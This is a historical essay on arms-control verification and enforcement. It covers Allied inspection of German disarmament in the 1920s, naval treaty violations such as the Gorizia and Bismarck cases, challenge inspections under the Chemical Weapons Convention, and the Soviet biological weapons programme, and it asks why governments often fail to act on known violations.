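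Their conclusion is harder to reconcile with their own account of Germany's military work in the Soviet Union, which the Allies did not know about in its first years. Tanner writes that there were early signs of it but no hard evidence. The commissions had no right to inspect anything outside Germany. Some of this work may even have been legal, since Burns and Urquidi think private firms could make forbidden weapons abroad without breaking the letter of the treaty, even with army subsidies.

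The final control scheme also left out the German military budget, which Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the Allied commander, had included in a list of things to control in January 1919. Germany used this gap to invest in military research and, later, in new warship designs. Budget control might also have helped the Allies detect German military work abroad. From 1925 the army set aside nearly ten million marks for flying units, about two million of which went to the base at Lipetsk. An auditor might not have found that entry, but in 1930 the British General Staff found subsidies to arms firms by studying the published budget.

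By Nitze's standard, these gaps matter only if they hid something dangerous until it was too late to respond. About 120 fighter pilots trained at Lipetsk up to 1933. Their experience was valuable for a future air force, but the German army had only 70 aircraft in 1931. The press exposed the Soviet connection in 1926, more than eight years before Hitler openly repudiated the military limits. The Allies had plenty of time to respond, so the verification was adequate.

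### Bad faith or incapacity?

The Allies mostly agreed on what Germany had failed to do, but they disagreed about whether its government was unwilling or unable to comply. When their leaders met at San Remo in April 1920, the Italian prime minister, Francesco Nitti, said they could either charge Germany with bad faith or accept that it faced real difficulties. He and the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, thought the German government was sincere. The French premier, Alexandre Millerand, did not, and saw no point in talking to the Germans.

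The heads of the military commission's three branches disagreed about Germany's willingness to disarm in their reports for a conference at Boulogne that June. Bingham thought that the government and people were anxious to disarm but that internal chaos was holding them back. The officer in charge of manpower thought the government had made an effort. The head of the fortifications branch described a policy of passive obstruction, in which Germany gave way slowly under pressure and used up time. Foch wanted the Allies to condemn German "bad faith", but Lloyd George got them to change it to "lack of goodwill."

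Later evidence suggests that each side was right about a different group of Germans. The army was deliberately evading the treaty, but in 1920 the government really was struggling to control parts of the country, and some regional authorities were protecting the armed groups that Berlin had promised to disband. The compliance condition assumes a single decision-maker, which fits this case badly.

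National interests also affected how each ally read the reports. According to *Disarming Germany* (Hauser, 2023), France mainly wanted to neutralise German land forces, while Britain was more concerned about sea power and new air technology. Britain got what it wanted early. The German fleet was down to treaty size by August 1921, and the air commission finished its work in early 1922. Most of the remaining violations concerned the army, the police and the munitions factories. These mattered much more to a country that bordered Germany, and Britain lost little by leaving them unanswered.

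French leaders could also use German violations to justify keeping troops on the Rhine, which they trusted more than any disarmament clause. Tanner argues that Foch had kept disarmament out of the 1918 armistice for a similar reason, since a large Allied force would have been harder to justify against a disarmed Germany. German governments therefore had some reason to suspect that no amount of compliance would satisfy Paris.

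Voting rules on the military commission made this worse. France had four of the nine votes, Britain had two, and Italy, Japan and Belgium had one each, so France needed only Belgium's support for a majority. In 1923, after British complaints, the Conference of Ambassadors required unanimity instead, which gave the British officers a veto. Tanner says the commission's work slowed considerably afterwards. The new rule was not the only cause, because inspections had almost stopped that year for another reason.

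### The ultimatum, the Ruhr and the Rhineland

The Allies tried three kinds of pressure, with very different results.

By January 1921 Germany had missed many of its deadlines, and the Allies could not agree on whether to threaten it. Lloyd George would not let them use an official note to threaten to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, so they decided to leak the threat to the press. Little changed. In March Allied troops occupied Düsseldorf and two other towns because Germany had defaulted on its reparations, the payments it owed for war damage. In the London ultimatum of 5 May, the Allies openly threatened to occupy the Ruhr unless Germany accepted their demands at once.

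Germany accepted the ultimatum. By mid-August Foch's committee could report that the army was down to 100,000 men, that the weapons marked for destruction were gone, and that conscription was over. Some of this was under way before May, so the ultimatum was not the only cause, but progress clearly sped up. Britain and France had made the threat together, and after Düsseldorf Germany had reason to believe it. Germany could also avoid the penalty by complying.

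This last condition was missing in January 1923, when French and Belgian troops did occupy the Ruhr. They went in over reparations rather than disarmament, and Britain dissociated itself from the operation. The German government responded with passive resistance and refused to cooperate with any inspection that included French or Belgian officers. Inspectors made three visits that year without those officers, and then the British declined to continue without their colleagues. Regular inspection did not resume until September 1924. The Allies had already carried out their main threat over a different dispute, so Germany could now obstruct the inspectors without much fear of a harsher response.

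Germany let the inspectors back only after another ultimatum, a change of government in Paris and the prospect of a reparations settlement. In June 1924 it agreed to a "general inspection" of its remaining arms. That November the foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, told an audience in Dortmund that this would be the final act of Allied control and that the commission would surely find Germany "completely disarmed", according to The Press' *Military Control* (1924).

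Between September 1924 and January 1925 the commission's officers made more than 2,000 visits, and Tanner reports that Germany had met the disarmament terms in 95 percent of cases. That figure can mislead, because such a count can give a missing list of field bakeries the same weight as a secret General Staff. Burns and Urquidi stress that Germany had not corrected most of the violations on a 1922 Allied list, and that inspectors found many new ones. The General Staff was back under another name, the army was training short-term recruits, and the police still resembled a military force.

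The Allies responded by announcing that their troops would stay in the northern Rhineland, around Cologne. Under the treaty, the troops were to leave on 10 January 1925 if Germany had complied. The Allies then took five months to specify Germany's violations, partly because they disagreed about how much the violations mattered. The Germans complained, fairly, that they could not correct faults that nobody had specified. In June they received a list with thirteen headings and several dozen charges.

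This pressure worked slowly. In July the German government appointed a general to cooperate with the commission, and on 20 October Krupp began to demolish its large gun-making plants. In November Foch's committee, which was rarely generous, reported "genuine efforts" and only three open questions, about the General Staff, the police and secret military associations. The last troops left the northern zone at the end of January 1926, although Germany had settled none of these questions. Other Allied troops stayed further south until 1930.

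Delaying the evacuation had advantages as a penalty. The Allies could impose it without moving troops, and it withheld something Stresemann's government badly wanted. The promise to evacuate if Germany complied was also more believable than the threat of another occupation like that of the Ruhr. But relations were improving for other reasons in those months, so it is hard to say how much of the progress the delay produced.

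### Locarno and the withdrawal

In October 1925 Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Belgium agreed on the Locarno treaties, which guaranteed Germany's western frontiers. Germany joined the League of Nations in September 1926. The British government considered this a better protection against war than counting police barracks, and it wanted the commission withdrawn.

Officially, the commission would stay until Germany carried out its obligations, and in February 1926 the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that he therefore could not say when it would leave (Hansard, 1926). Over the following months Germany made little progress, and the inspectors discovered that it was modernising fortifications on its eastern border. By October the Allies were complaining again about short-term recruits and arms exports.

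The Allies decided to leave anyway. Britain proposed a "minimum programme" of remaining demands in November, and France gave up its wish for permanent League inspectors in the Rhineland. On 12 December the governments agreed to withdraw the military commission on 31 January 1927. Morgan, who became a bitter critic of the decision, said the Allies had agreed to withdraw in spite of known violations in exchange for Locarno.

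One of those violations had become public only days before the agreement, when the *Manchester Guardian* reported that the German army had produced warplanes, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union and brought them home. According to Tanner, German Social Democrats had leaked the story, which then came up in the German parliament, and the Soviet Union confirmed it. The Allies took no action. Tanner thinks they were now more worried about driving Germany into an alliance with the Soviet Union than about the violations. If so, they had reason to acquiesce, because a response might have undone Locarno and brought about the alliance they feared.

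The Allies still secured some of their demands despite withdrawing the commission. Around the day it closed, the two sides settled the fortifications dispute, and Germany agreed to destroy 28 of the 88 works that the Allies had objected to. Germany let individual Allied experts visit, and by the middle of 1927 they had confirmed the demolitions. In May Germany also passed the law on arms exports that the Allies had wanted. On these points, negotiating demands with a definite end achieved more than years of general complaints.

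### The League never used Article 213

After January 1927, the only remaining right of inspection was under Article 213, which the League had prepared to use. In 1924 its Council adopted a scheme under which at least three experts of different nationalities would carry out any local investigation, and in 1925 it gave these teams extensive rights of entry and search. The Council also wrote to Germany, Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria that it was confident of their cooperation, but it did not get the assent it wanted.

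No investigation of Germany under Article 213 ever took place, according to the notes in the U.S. State Department's *Section V.—General articles (Art. 211 to 213)*. Tanner says some Allied military experts who stayed until 1930 supervised Germany under that article, but they had no right to inspect. The only case to reach the Council came under the matching clause in Hungary's treaty. In January 1928, Austrian customs officers on the Hungarian border stopped five wagons of machine-gun parts from Italy that had been declared as "machine parts." The Council could not establish where the parts were going, and passed a resolution regretting Hungary's handling of the case.

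The League did little with the evidence it already had. In November 1933 a member of Parliament asked the British government to publish the military commission's final report. Anthony Eden, then a junior minister, replied that the report had gone to the League in July 1927 and was still in its archives. He said publication was for the League to decide (Hansard, 1933).

France came closest to using Article 213. In August 1933, six months after Hitler became chancellor, it sent London a dossier on German rearmament and asked for comments. The War Office agreed with about 90 percent of it. The Foreign Office did not reply for three months, and then said that accusing Germany under the article would be unwise while there was still hope for the world disarmament conference, which Germany had just left. In January 1934 the Foreign Office warned that taking the matter to the League would bring Britain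 and France into direct conflict, and the French apparently dropped the idea. That May an MP, Geoffrey Mander, asked for an inquiry under Article 213 to establish the facts and test Germany's willingness to comply. Eden replied that negotiations were still proceeding (Hansard, 1934).

The British foreign secretary, John Simon, also gave the French a stronger reason, that much of the British evidence came from secret sources and would not stand up as proof. Burns and Urquidi see the lack of usable evidence as a real loss from the commission's departure. Military attachés and spies detected German violations about as well as the inspectors had, but nobody could present their reports to the League. If Iklé was right that the public needs impartial evidence, inspectors can make a response more likely even when they discover nothing new. An investigation under Article 213 would have met Simon's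 objection, but his own government opposed it.

### Did the remaining violations matter?

The Allies were arguably right to leave in 1927. A month later General Wilhelm Heye, Seeckt's successor, told the German cabinet that the army had hidden about 350,000 rifles, 12,000 machine guns and 675 artillery pieces, with enough ammunition for one day of battle. The rifles equalled about 6 percent of the number that Germany had destroyed by 1922. The army had no tanks, heavy artillery or gas weapons. In 1930 the chief of the British General Staff, George Milne, listed eight kinds of German violation in detail but still did not consider the German army a menace to the peace of Europe. He thought it was preparing for a large expansion later.

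Germany also did not rush to rearm after the inspectors left. The historian Berenice Carroll studied the army's mobilisation plans and found no significant increase in the general level of rearmament after 1927. When Hitler ordered a threefold expansion in late 1933, shortages of arms and equipment delayed it by about eighteen months.

Germany was unwilling to disarm but stayed close to its limits until 1933. This is weak evidence against the thesis, because there were no inspectors for six of those years. Carroll attributes the restraint to other things, including the fear of sanctions, the risk of discovery by ordinary intelligence, and the many Germans who approved of disarmament. Burns and Urquidi add the shortage of money. The years from 1920 to 1922 are stronger evidence against the thesis. Inspectors backed by an army got a resentful country to destroy almost six million rifles without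 changing anyone's mind about the treaty. That success depended on the Allies' willingness to threaten Germany together, which lasted only about two years.

Some people thought the inspections did harm. Lord Newton, a Conservative peer who had friends on the commission, told the House of Lords in April 1925 that control commissions kept the spirit of revenge alive. He blamed the German military for prolonging the inspections by obstructing them over trifles, but suggested that anyone would do the same if German, Turkish and Bulgarian officers were inspecting Britain (Hansard, 1925). Lord Salisbury replied for the government that Germany was still in default on important matters and that he saw no other way to enforce the Allies' rights. In 1933 the German general Wilhelm Groener argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the ban on conscription had pushed young men into paramilitary groups, including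 the Nazis. Tanner concludes that the political damage eventually outweighed any gain in security.

Germans resented the inspectors, and Hitler exploited that resentment. But they also resented the reparations, the lost territory and the occupation of the Ruhr, and nobody has found a way to separate the effect of the inspectors from the effects of these other grievances. The promise of general disarmament probably did more damage than the visits to factories. It gave Germany an argument that many people in Britain accepted, and by the time Hitler brought back conscription in March 1935, few of them thought the old limits were worth enforcing.

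## Governments that know of a violation and do not act

In the Washington naval treaty of February 1922, the main Allied powers agreed to limit their own fleets but appointed nobody to check, while Allied inspectors were still counting rifles in Germany. The United States and Britain each accepted a ceiling of 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, but none could exceed 10,000 tons.

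### Naval limits without inspectors

The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American ships, half of them still under construction, if Britain scrapped 23 and Japan 25. The United States eventually gave up 771,000 tons, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012), a specialist blog. Despite the size of these cuts, Burns and Urquidi found no sign that the negotiators considered an inspectorate. Each navy relied on its attachés, the officers it posted to embassies abroad, and they rarely complained that they lacked information.

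The limits suited the governments that accepted them. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference*, notes that Britain had told its armed forces in 1919 to plan on ten years without a major war, and was already cutting its navy. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had designed a huge building programme that his government could not afford, and he wanted an excuse to drop it. Japan's admirals wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage but accepted 60 because the alternative was a building race, and "it is obvious that the Empire cannot compete with the United States numerically." In the compliance condition, Japan put a low value on R, the open race, because it expected to lose.

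Sources disagree on how well the navies kept to the treaty. Burns and Urquidi conclude that its signatories appear to have honoured it, while Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on warship history, describes extensive cheating and names Japan's Mogami-class cruisers as probably the worst offenders. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because some limits were easier to check than others. A battleship takes years to build on an open slipway, so an attaché can count battleships, and nobody built secret ones in the 1920s. Weight is much harder to observe. The treaty measured "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Naval Gazing notes that no ship was ever in that condition, so the figure had to be calculated. The navies kept to the limits that rivals could check by sight, but several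 broke the weight limit. This is some evidence that monitoring mattered, even in a treaty without inspectors.

A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended the tonnage ceilings to American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines. But Japan's leaders increasingly wanted an empire in Asia, and in December 1934 they gave the required two years' notice that they would leave the Washington treaty. They demanded equality with the two larger navies and walked out of the next London conference in January 1936 when they did not get it. Burns and Urquidi think a credible American threat to start building might have made Japan reconsider. American voters had become so attached to naval cuts that President Roosevelt could not make that threat, and the US fleet was still below its treaty limits.

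Inspectors would have been useful only on the many Pacific islands where the treaty barred new fortifications. From the late 1920s, American officers suspected Japan of fortifying the islands it held, and no foreign naval observer could visit them. Japanese records later did not support the suspicion, but by then it had helped convince American officials that Japan would not keep any agreement.

### An Italian cruiser at Gibraltar

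In August 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was off Spain, where civil war had just broken out, when aviation fuel exploded on board and wrecked part of the bow. It put into the British naval base at Gibraltar for repairs. A floating ship displaces its own weight of water, so engineers who can measure a hull in dock, and know how deep it sat on arrival, can work out what it weighs. They then subtract the fuel. The naval blogger Eger writes that dockyard workers and naval staff easily saw that *Gorizia* was far over its official 10,000 tons and reported this to their superiors. Wikipedia's *Zara-class cruiser* puts the standard displacement of *Gorizia* and its three sister ships at 11,326 to 11,712 tons, or 13 to 17 percent over the limit. (Eger's figure is higher, but probably includes much of the fuel.)

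Britain had obtained excellent evidence of a violation without inspectors, spies or a dispute over access. Eger writes that Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, never raised it with Rome. Eger cites no document for this and gives no reason, so the explanation has to be inferred from what else Britain was trying to get from Italy that year.

Britain wanted Italy to sign a new naval treaty. The Washington limits would expire at midnight on 31 December 1936, Time reported, and Britain, the United States and France had signed a replacement in London that March. The new treaty limited the size and guns of ships rather than total tonnage. In February, Italy's delegates had told Eden that they were not ready to sign, citing technical difficulties, according to the newspaper report *Naval Parleys*. *World Navies* reported that Mussolini would not join naval talks while the League of Nations kept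 up its sanctions over his invasion of Ethiopia, which was probably the real obstacle. The League lifted those sanctions in July. *Gorizia* arrived at Gibraltar the next month, when Britain could hope to bring Italy back to the negotiations.

Britain kept trying to get Italy to accept limits on its battleships. On 24 December the British ambassador in Rome asked whether Italy would agree to put no gun larger than 14 inches on future battleships, according to the American ambassador's report, *The Ambassador in Italy (Phillips) to the Secretary of State*. Italy joined the London treaty in December 1938, according to the Auckland Star's *Naval Treaty* (1938). By then it was building four battleships of about 40,000 tons each. It had begun the first two in 1934, when the Washington treaty still limited each battleship to 35,000 tons.

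A complaint would also have gained Britain little. Nobody could take 1,500 tons off a finished cruiser, and Britain particularly wanted to avoid the natural response, which was to build heavier cruisers. It needed many cruisers to protect its trade and preferred small ones, and the new treaty capped them at 8,000 tons. The extra Italian weight went largely into armour, which proved less valuable than it looked. In March 1941, British battleships firing 15-inch guns at point-blank range wrecked two of *Gorizia*'s three sister ships at night off Cape Matapan. In 1936, Britain's payoff from letting the violation pass (S) was only slightly below its payoff from a treaty that Italy kept (C), and well above its payoff from a new arms race (R).

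### German battleships that were too heavy

Britain had more to fear from Germany. On 18 June 1935, three months after Hitler repudiated the Versailles limits, the two governments agreed in an exchange of notes that the German fleet would never exceed 35 percent of the British Commonwealth's. NavWeaps' *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* reproduces the British text, which calls the ratio a "permanent relationship". In Hansard (1935), the First Lord of the Admiralty put the German limit at about 166,000 tons of capital ships and 403,000 tons overall. According to a telegram published by the U.S. State Department, the British were "pleasurably surprised" that the Germans accepted their reading of the ratio within two days of the talks opening.

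The limit was easy for Germany to accept. Burns and Urquidi observe that Germany had so much building to do that it would have needed many years to reach 35 percent, with or without the treaty. The limit did not restrain Germany during those years, and signing it ended Hitler's diplomatic isolation and divided Britain from France. Before the end of June he had assured his naval commander, Erich Raeder, that the fleet would eventually reach full strength and fight Britain, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Joachim von Ribbentrop after the Conclusion of the German-British Naval Treaty*. Hitler therefore saw no lasting gain from the limit, but the British Admiralty did, because the agreement promised information about German building plans.

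Some of that information was false. In July 1936 Germany declared that its new battleship, the future *Bismarck*, would displace 35,000 tons, and a year later it formally accepted that figure as the limit for any battleship. According to NavWeaps, the design exceeded the limit by 7,600 tons, or more than a fifth. Burns and Urquidi wrongly reported in 1968 that the evidence did not corroborate the charges of oversized German ships made at the Nuremberg trials.

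Britain's knowledge is less certain here than in the case of *Gorizia*. According to a transcript on the Battleship Bismarck Website, Raeder agreed at Nuremberg that any foreign expert who sighted two earlier German ships would have realised that a planned 10,000 tons had become 26,000. An increase from 35,000 to 42,600 tons is harder to spot, especially before the ship is afloat. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, some officers in naval intelligence argued by early 1937 that the Germans were probably lying about the ship's size, armament and draught. Others in the Admiralty were reassured by the shallow draught Germany had declared, which they took as a sign that it was designing ships for the Baltic. The case is partly a failure of detection, and to that extent it counts against the thesis.

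But Britain had little wish to find out. Weapons and Warfare suggests that a close look might have shown that Britain should build bigger ships too, and that trusting Germany cost less. A British official paper quoted in Knowledge (XXG)'s *Anglo-German Naval Agreement* explains the reluctance further. Germany was so short of raw materials and foreign currency, and so busy rearming on land and in the air, that it seemed unlikely to go far beyond 35 percent for some years. If the agreement collapsed, however, Britain would lose its guide to German intentions and might eventually face an attempt at naval parity. The paper concluded that Britain had "every interest in avoiding a denunciation". Accusing Germany over one ship would have put the agreement at risk. Hitler denounced it anyway in April 1939.

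Britain was more willing to confront Japan than Italy. In February 1938 the British, American and French governments asked Japan whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. Japan refused to say, and by the end of June the three had raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. They had far less evidence about Japan's ships than Britain had obtained about Italy's at Gibraltar. But Japan had never signed the London treaty, which contained a clause releasing its members from the limits if an outsider exceeded them. The three governments could use that clause without proving that anyone had cheated or losing a treaty partner.

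### How a challenge inspection would work

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every party the right to request a challenge inspection of any place on another party's territory, declared or undeclared, but none had used this right by July 2025. The requesting government describes its suspicion to the OPCW's director-general. The inspection then goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it as frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope. The accused government and a few allies therefore cannot block it.

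The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. They go to the edge of the site and begin watching the exits while the two sides negotiate over how much of it to open. The host must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. It may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit the inspectors to rooms they pick at random, but it must make every reasonable effort to show in other ways that it is hiding nothing illegal. The inspectors then have 84 hours to inspect the site. Their report goes to the Executive Council, which considers whether the host broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did abuse that right, it may have to pay for the inspection.

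In the worst case, a host government has about five days between learning of the inspection request and letting inspectors in. That is too little time to dismantle a production plant and remove every chemical trace, but it could be enough to remove a few flasks of nerve agent.

Several governments have had grounds to request an inspection. The United States began accusing Iran of keeping a chemical weapons programme soon after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. Iran denied it, but the United States never asked inspectors to settle the question. After the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in March 2018, Britain accused Russia of having made the nerve agent and named a research institute at Shikhany. Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples from Salisbury rather than send inspectors to Shikhany. This was sensible, because the samples were available and Russia could have moved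 any small stock from Shikhany.

Syria is the hardest case to explain. According to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma on 7 April 2018, killing about 43 people and injuring more than 500. In 2020 an OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* calls this the first time the inspectorate had formally charged a member with using chemical weapons. Inspectors had also doubted for years that Syria had declared all its stocks. The undeclared items they found in 2026, with the new government's help, indicate that they were right.

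Governments that wanted the facts about the attacks had less need of a challenge inspection, because the OPCW was already sending fact-finding missions with Syria's consent. Those missions could establish that somebody had used chlorine or sarin, but they were not a substitute for searching undeclared bases. A search needed Syrian escorts in the middle of a war, and Syria could have delayed one by citing the inspectors' safety, since attackers had blown up a vehicle in an OPCW convoy in 2014. If Syria had refused outright, the matter would have gone to the UN Security Council, where Russia had repeatedly used its veto to protect the Syrian government. The accusers could expect a refusal without consequences or, worse, an inspection that found nothing and let Syria claim innocence.

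### Sverdlovsk and the Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations under Article V. Under Article VI it can complain to the Security Council, submitting whatever evidence it has, and the other parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Any of the Council's five permanent members, which once included the Soviet Union, can veto such an investigation.

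In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The American government had become suspicious by early 1980, and in March it asked Moscow for an explanation. The Soviet government replied that people had eaten contaminated meat. Washington made its concern public during the convention's first review conference and later accused the Soviet Union of a violation, but it never filed a complaint under Article VI.

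The United States did not have proof that the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk came from a military facility. Anthrax can spread through bad meat, and some American scientists found that Soviet explanation plausible. The question stayed open until after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin blamed the military, and a team under the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson went to the city to find out where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military compound, and animals had died in villages further along the same line, a pattern that contaminated meat would not produce. Inspectors could probably have established this in 1979, when doctors were still treating patients. The early years of the dispute were therefore mainly a failure of verification and provide little evidence about political will.

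The evidence improved sharply in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, defected to Britain. He described a secret programme that was turning plague and other diseases into weapons. It had started in the early 1970s, involved tens of thousands of people, and was run behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Britain and the United States now had a senior witness to what was probably the largest violation in the history of arms control, but they decided to say nothing in public. In May 1990 their ambassadors in Moscow delivered a confidential protest, and Margaret Thatcher and President Bush then raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev. Both governments were negotiating with Gorbachev over German unification and cuts in nuclear weapons, and they feared that a scandal would strengthen his opponents.

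The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have created one, until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. The parties set up a working group in December 2022 to consider verification again, and in September 2025 President Trump proposed an AI system for verifying the convention to the UN General Assembly, without describing how it would work. Russia is the only government that has ever used Article VI, which lets a party complain to the Security Council about a violation. In 2022 it complained about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine and proposed an investigation. Only China voted with Russia, while three members voted against and ten abstained. The United States says in its compliance reports that Russia still has an offensive biological programme, but it has never taken that charge to the Council.

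So governments have been reluctant to use the formal procedure under both conventions, although only one has an inspectorate. An inspectorate removes lack of proof as a reason for silence, but the other reasons remain.

### What an accuser stands to lose

Britain needed Italy's signature in 1936, saw no better option than its naval agreement with Germany in the late 1930s, and needed Gorbachev's cooperation in 1990. Each time, it valued its relationship with the violator more than correcting the violation. In the chemical and biological cases, governments had more to lose than their relationship with the violator.

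One reason governments do not act is that acting may expose an intelligence source. A request for a challenge inspection has to name a place, and a government that names the right building in a closed military town reveals that it has an informant or can see more than its rival thought. The rival can then look for the informant or move the work. Pasechnik was already safe in Britain when the ambassadors went to see Gorbachev's staff, which made his information easier to use than that of an agent still in his post. In 1934 John Simon, the British foreign secretary, raised the same difficulty over the evidence of German rearmament. An inspection could in principle produce public proof of what the accuser knows secretly, but the accuser has to risk its source first.

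A government that accuses another of a violation may have to accept inspections itself. After the private protest of 1990, American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and a Soviet team toured American laboratories that December. A 1992 agreement with Russia led to further exchanges, in which Russian inspectors visited Pfizer drug plants. Russia never opened its military biological laboratories, and the exchanges died out in the mid-1990s. American drug companies remembered the visits when governments considered the protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the American government gave the risk to commercial and defence secrets as a reason for rejecting it. Congress had already shown the same concern about chemical inspections in a 1998 law that lets the president refuse a challenge inspection in the United States if it might threaten national security,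 a right that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not grant. A government that keeps such an exception is in a weak position to demand inspections in other countries.

Finally, the accusation may prove wrong. In the summer of 1993 the United States said that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited for weeks in and around the Persian Gulf until Saudi inspectors, accompanied by American experts, searched its containers in the port of Dammam. They found none of the chemicals. The United States refused to apologise, and Chinese officials have cited the incident ever since as a reason to distrust American intelligence.

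An accusation that fails can also make people doubt one that is true. In 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying fungal toxins, known as "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia. Meselson and other scientists found that samples of the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen from bee droppings. The US government never withdrew the accusation, which made it easier to doubt its correct accusation about Sverdlovsk. Mistaken intelligence about Iraq had a similar effect. According to *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*, a US commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" about Iraq's weapons before the invasion. When David Cameron asked the House of Commons in August 2013 to support military action over a sarin attack near Damascus, he admitted that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and he lost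 the vote by 285 to 272.

A government that is nearly certain of a violation may still not request a challenge inspection, because the inspection might find nothing. If a successful inspection gains the accuser 4 points and an unsuccessful one loses it 6, the accuser should request one only if the chance of success is above 6 / (4 + 6), or 60 percent. It may be 95 percent sure that the other side has a secret stock, but the inspectors have to find the stock at the place named, after up to five days' warning and with parts of the site covered. If they would find a real stock half the time, the chance of success is about 48 percent, and the accuser stays silent. Shorter notice and better instruments would raise that chance, so engineers and treaty drafters can reduce this reason for silence, though not the need for a partner.

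### Is quiet diplomacy better than a public charge?

Many diplomats would object that a government can act on a violation without publicizing it. Complaining privately lets the violator stop without humiliation and avoids a quarrel that would make both sides less willing to compromise. The United States and the Soviet Union created a commission based on this principle.

The best example is Libya, which was running a secret nuclear weapons programme in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In March 2003 it approached Britain and offered to discuss its weapons. That October, American and British officials had a ship diverted to Italy and removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya. They kept the seizure quiet and used it in the talks. In December Libya publicly gave up the programme, and over the following months American aircraft and ships took the equipment away. A public accusation in October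 might have ended the talks. The secrecy helped, but Libya already had strong reasons to settle, since it wanted an end to its isolation and to American sanctions and had just watched the invasion of Iraq.

The Soviet case is less encouraging. The private protests of 1990 led to the visits of January 1991, which nobody had achieved through the convention in 15 years. The visitors saw enormous fermenters and chambers for testing explosive devices, but their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. Gorbachev never admitted the programme, and although Yeltsin did after the Soviet Union collapsed, the military laboratories stayed closed to visitors. It's hard to say whether publicity would have achieved more. Publicity would have embarrassed Gorbachev and might have helped the generals who ran the programme, but it would also have made it awkward for Western governments to drop the subject,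 as they largely did once the exchanges broke down.

Keeping a charge private makes it easier for the violator to retreat, which is the argument for secrecy, but it also makes it easier for the injured government to give up, because its voters do not know there was anything to pursue. In the notation used earlier, secrecy raises S. The approach to Libya worked because the American and British governments kept asking for something definite, the removal of the equipment, until they got it. By contrast, Britain made no request over *Gorizia*, if Eger is right.

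## Agreeing on inspection methods but not on limits: Geneva, the Baruch Plan and the test ban

Defeated Germany and the naval powers signed limits that some of them later broke. In three other negotiations, governments worked out in some detail how to check a limit but did not accept the limit itself. The League of Nations' disarmament conference of 1932–34 drafted rules for a permanent supervisory commission. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put the most dangerous parts of the atomic industry under international ownership. Between 1958 and 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators planned a worldwide network to detect nuclear tests.

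Each time, governments blamed much of the deadlock on inspection. Some probably meant it, while others used it as an excuse. A less revealing inspection method may persuade a government that really fears inspectors to sign, but one that does not want the limit will look for another objection.

### A permanent commission at Geneva

The League's conference opened in February 1932 with about 60 countries. A preparatory commission had spent years on a draft treaty, which it finished in December 1930 with blanks where the numbers of soldiers and weapons should have been. But the draft included a Permanent Disarmament Commission, which would sit at Geneva and watch over the treaty. Britain had proposed such a body in November 1930.

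In March 1933 the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, presented a new draft that filled in many of the blanks. It allowed France and Germany 200,000 soldiers each in Europe. The permanent commission would plan the complete abolition of military aircraft, provided that civil aviation could be effectively supervised, according to the Wairarapa Daily Times' *Disarmament* (1933). On 27 March the conference voted unanimously to take the British draft as its basis, the foreign secretary, John Simon, told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1933). By 1 June the conference had ordered a revised text for a second reading.

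Support for inspection was growing too. France wanted regular, automatic visits in every country, so that no country would have to accuse another to start one. The American delegate, Norman Davis, endorsed automatic and continuous supervision in May 1933, and Germany said it would accept any supervision that applied equally to everyone. Work on the rules continued even after Germany left the conference in October. A committee produced amended articles on the commission that December, and American officials reused them in 1934 for a proposal on the arms trade, according to a US State Department paper. Its drafter thought the power to investigate needed more precise limits but did not feel competent to write them.

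### What the governments at Geneva wanted

France wanted to know what would happen after an inspector found a violation. An essay in the Virginia Quarterly Review explains that the American refusal to join the League of Nations had weakened the threat of sanctions. The United States insisted on neutrals' right to trade, so its fleet could now conceivably oppose a British blockade instead of helping with it. French governments concluded that the League's guarantees were not enough and asked for firmer ones before they would cut their army.

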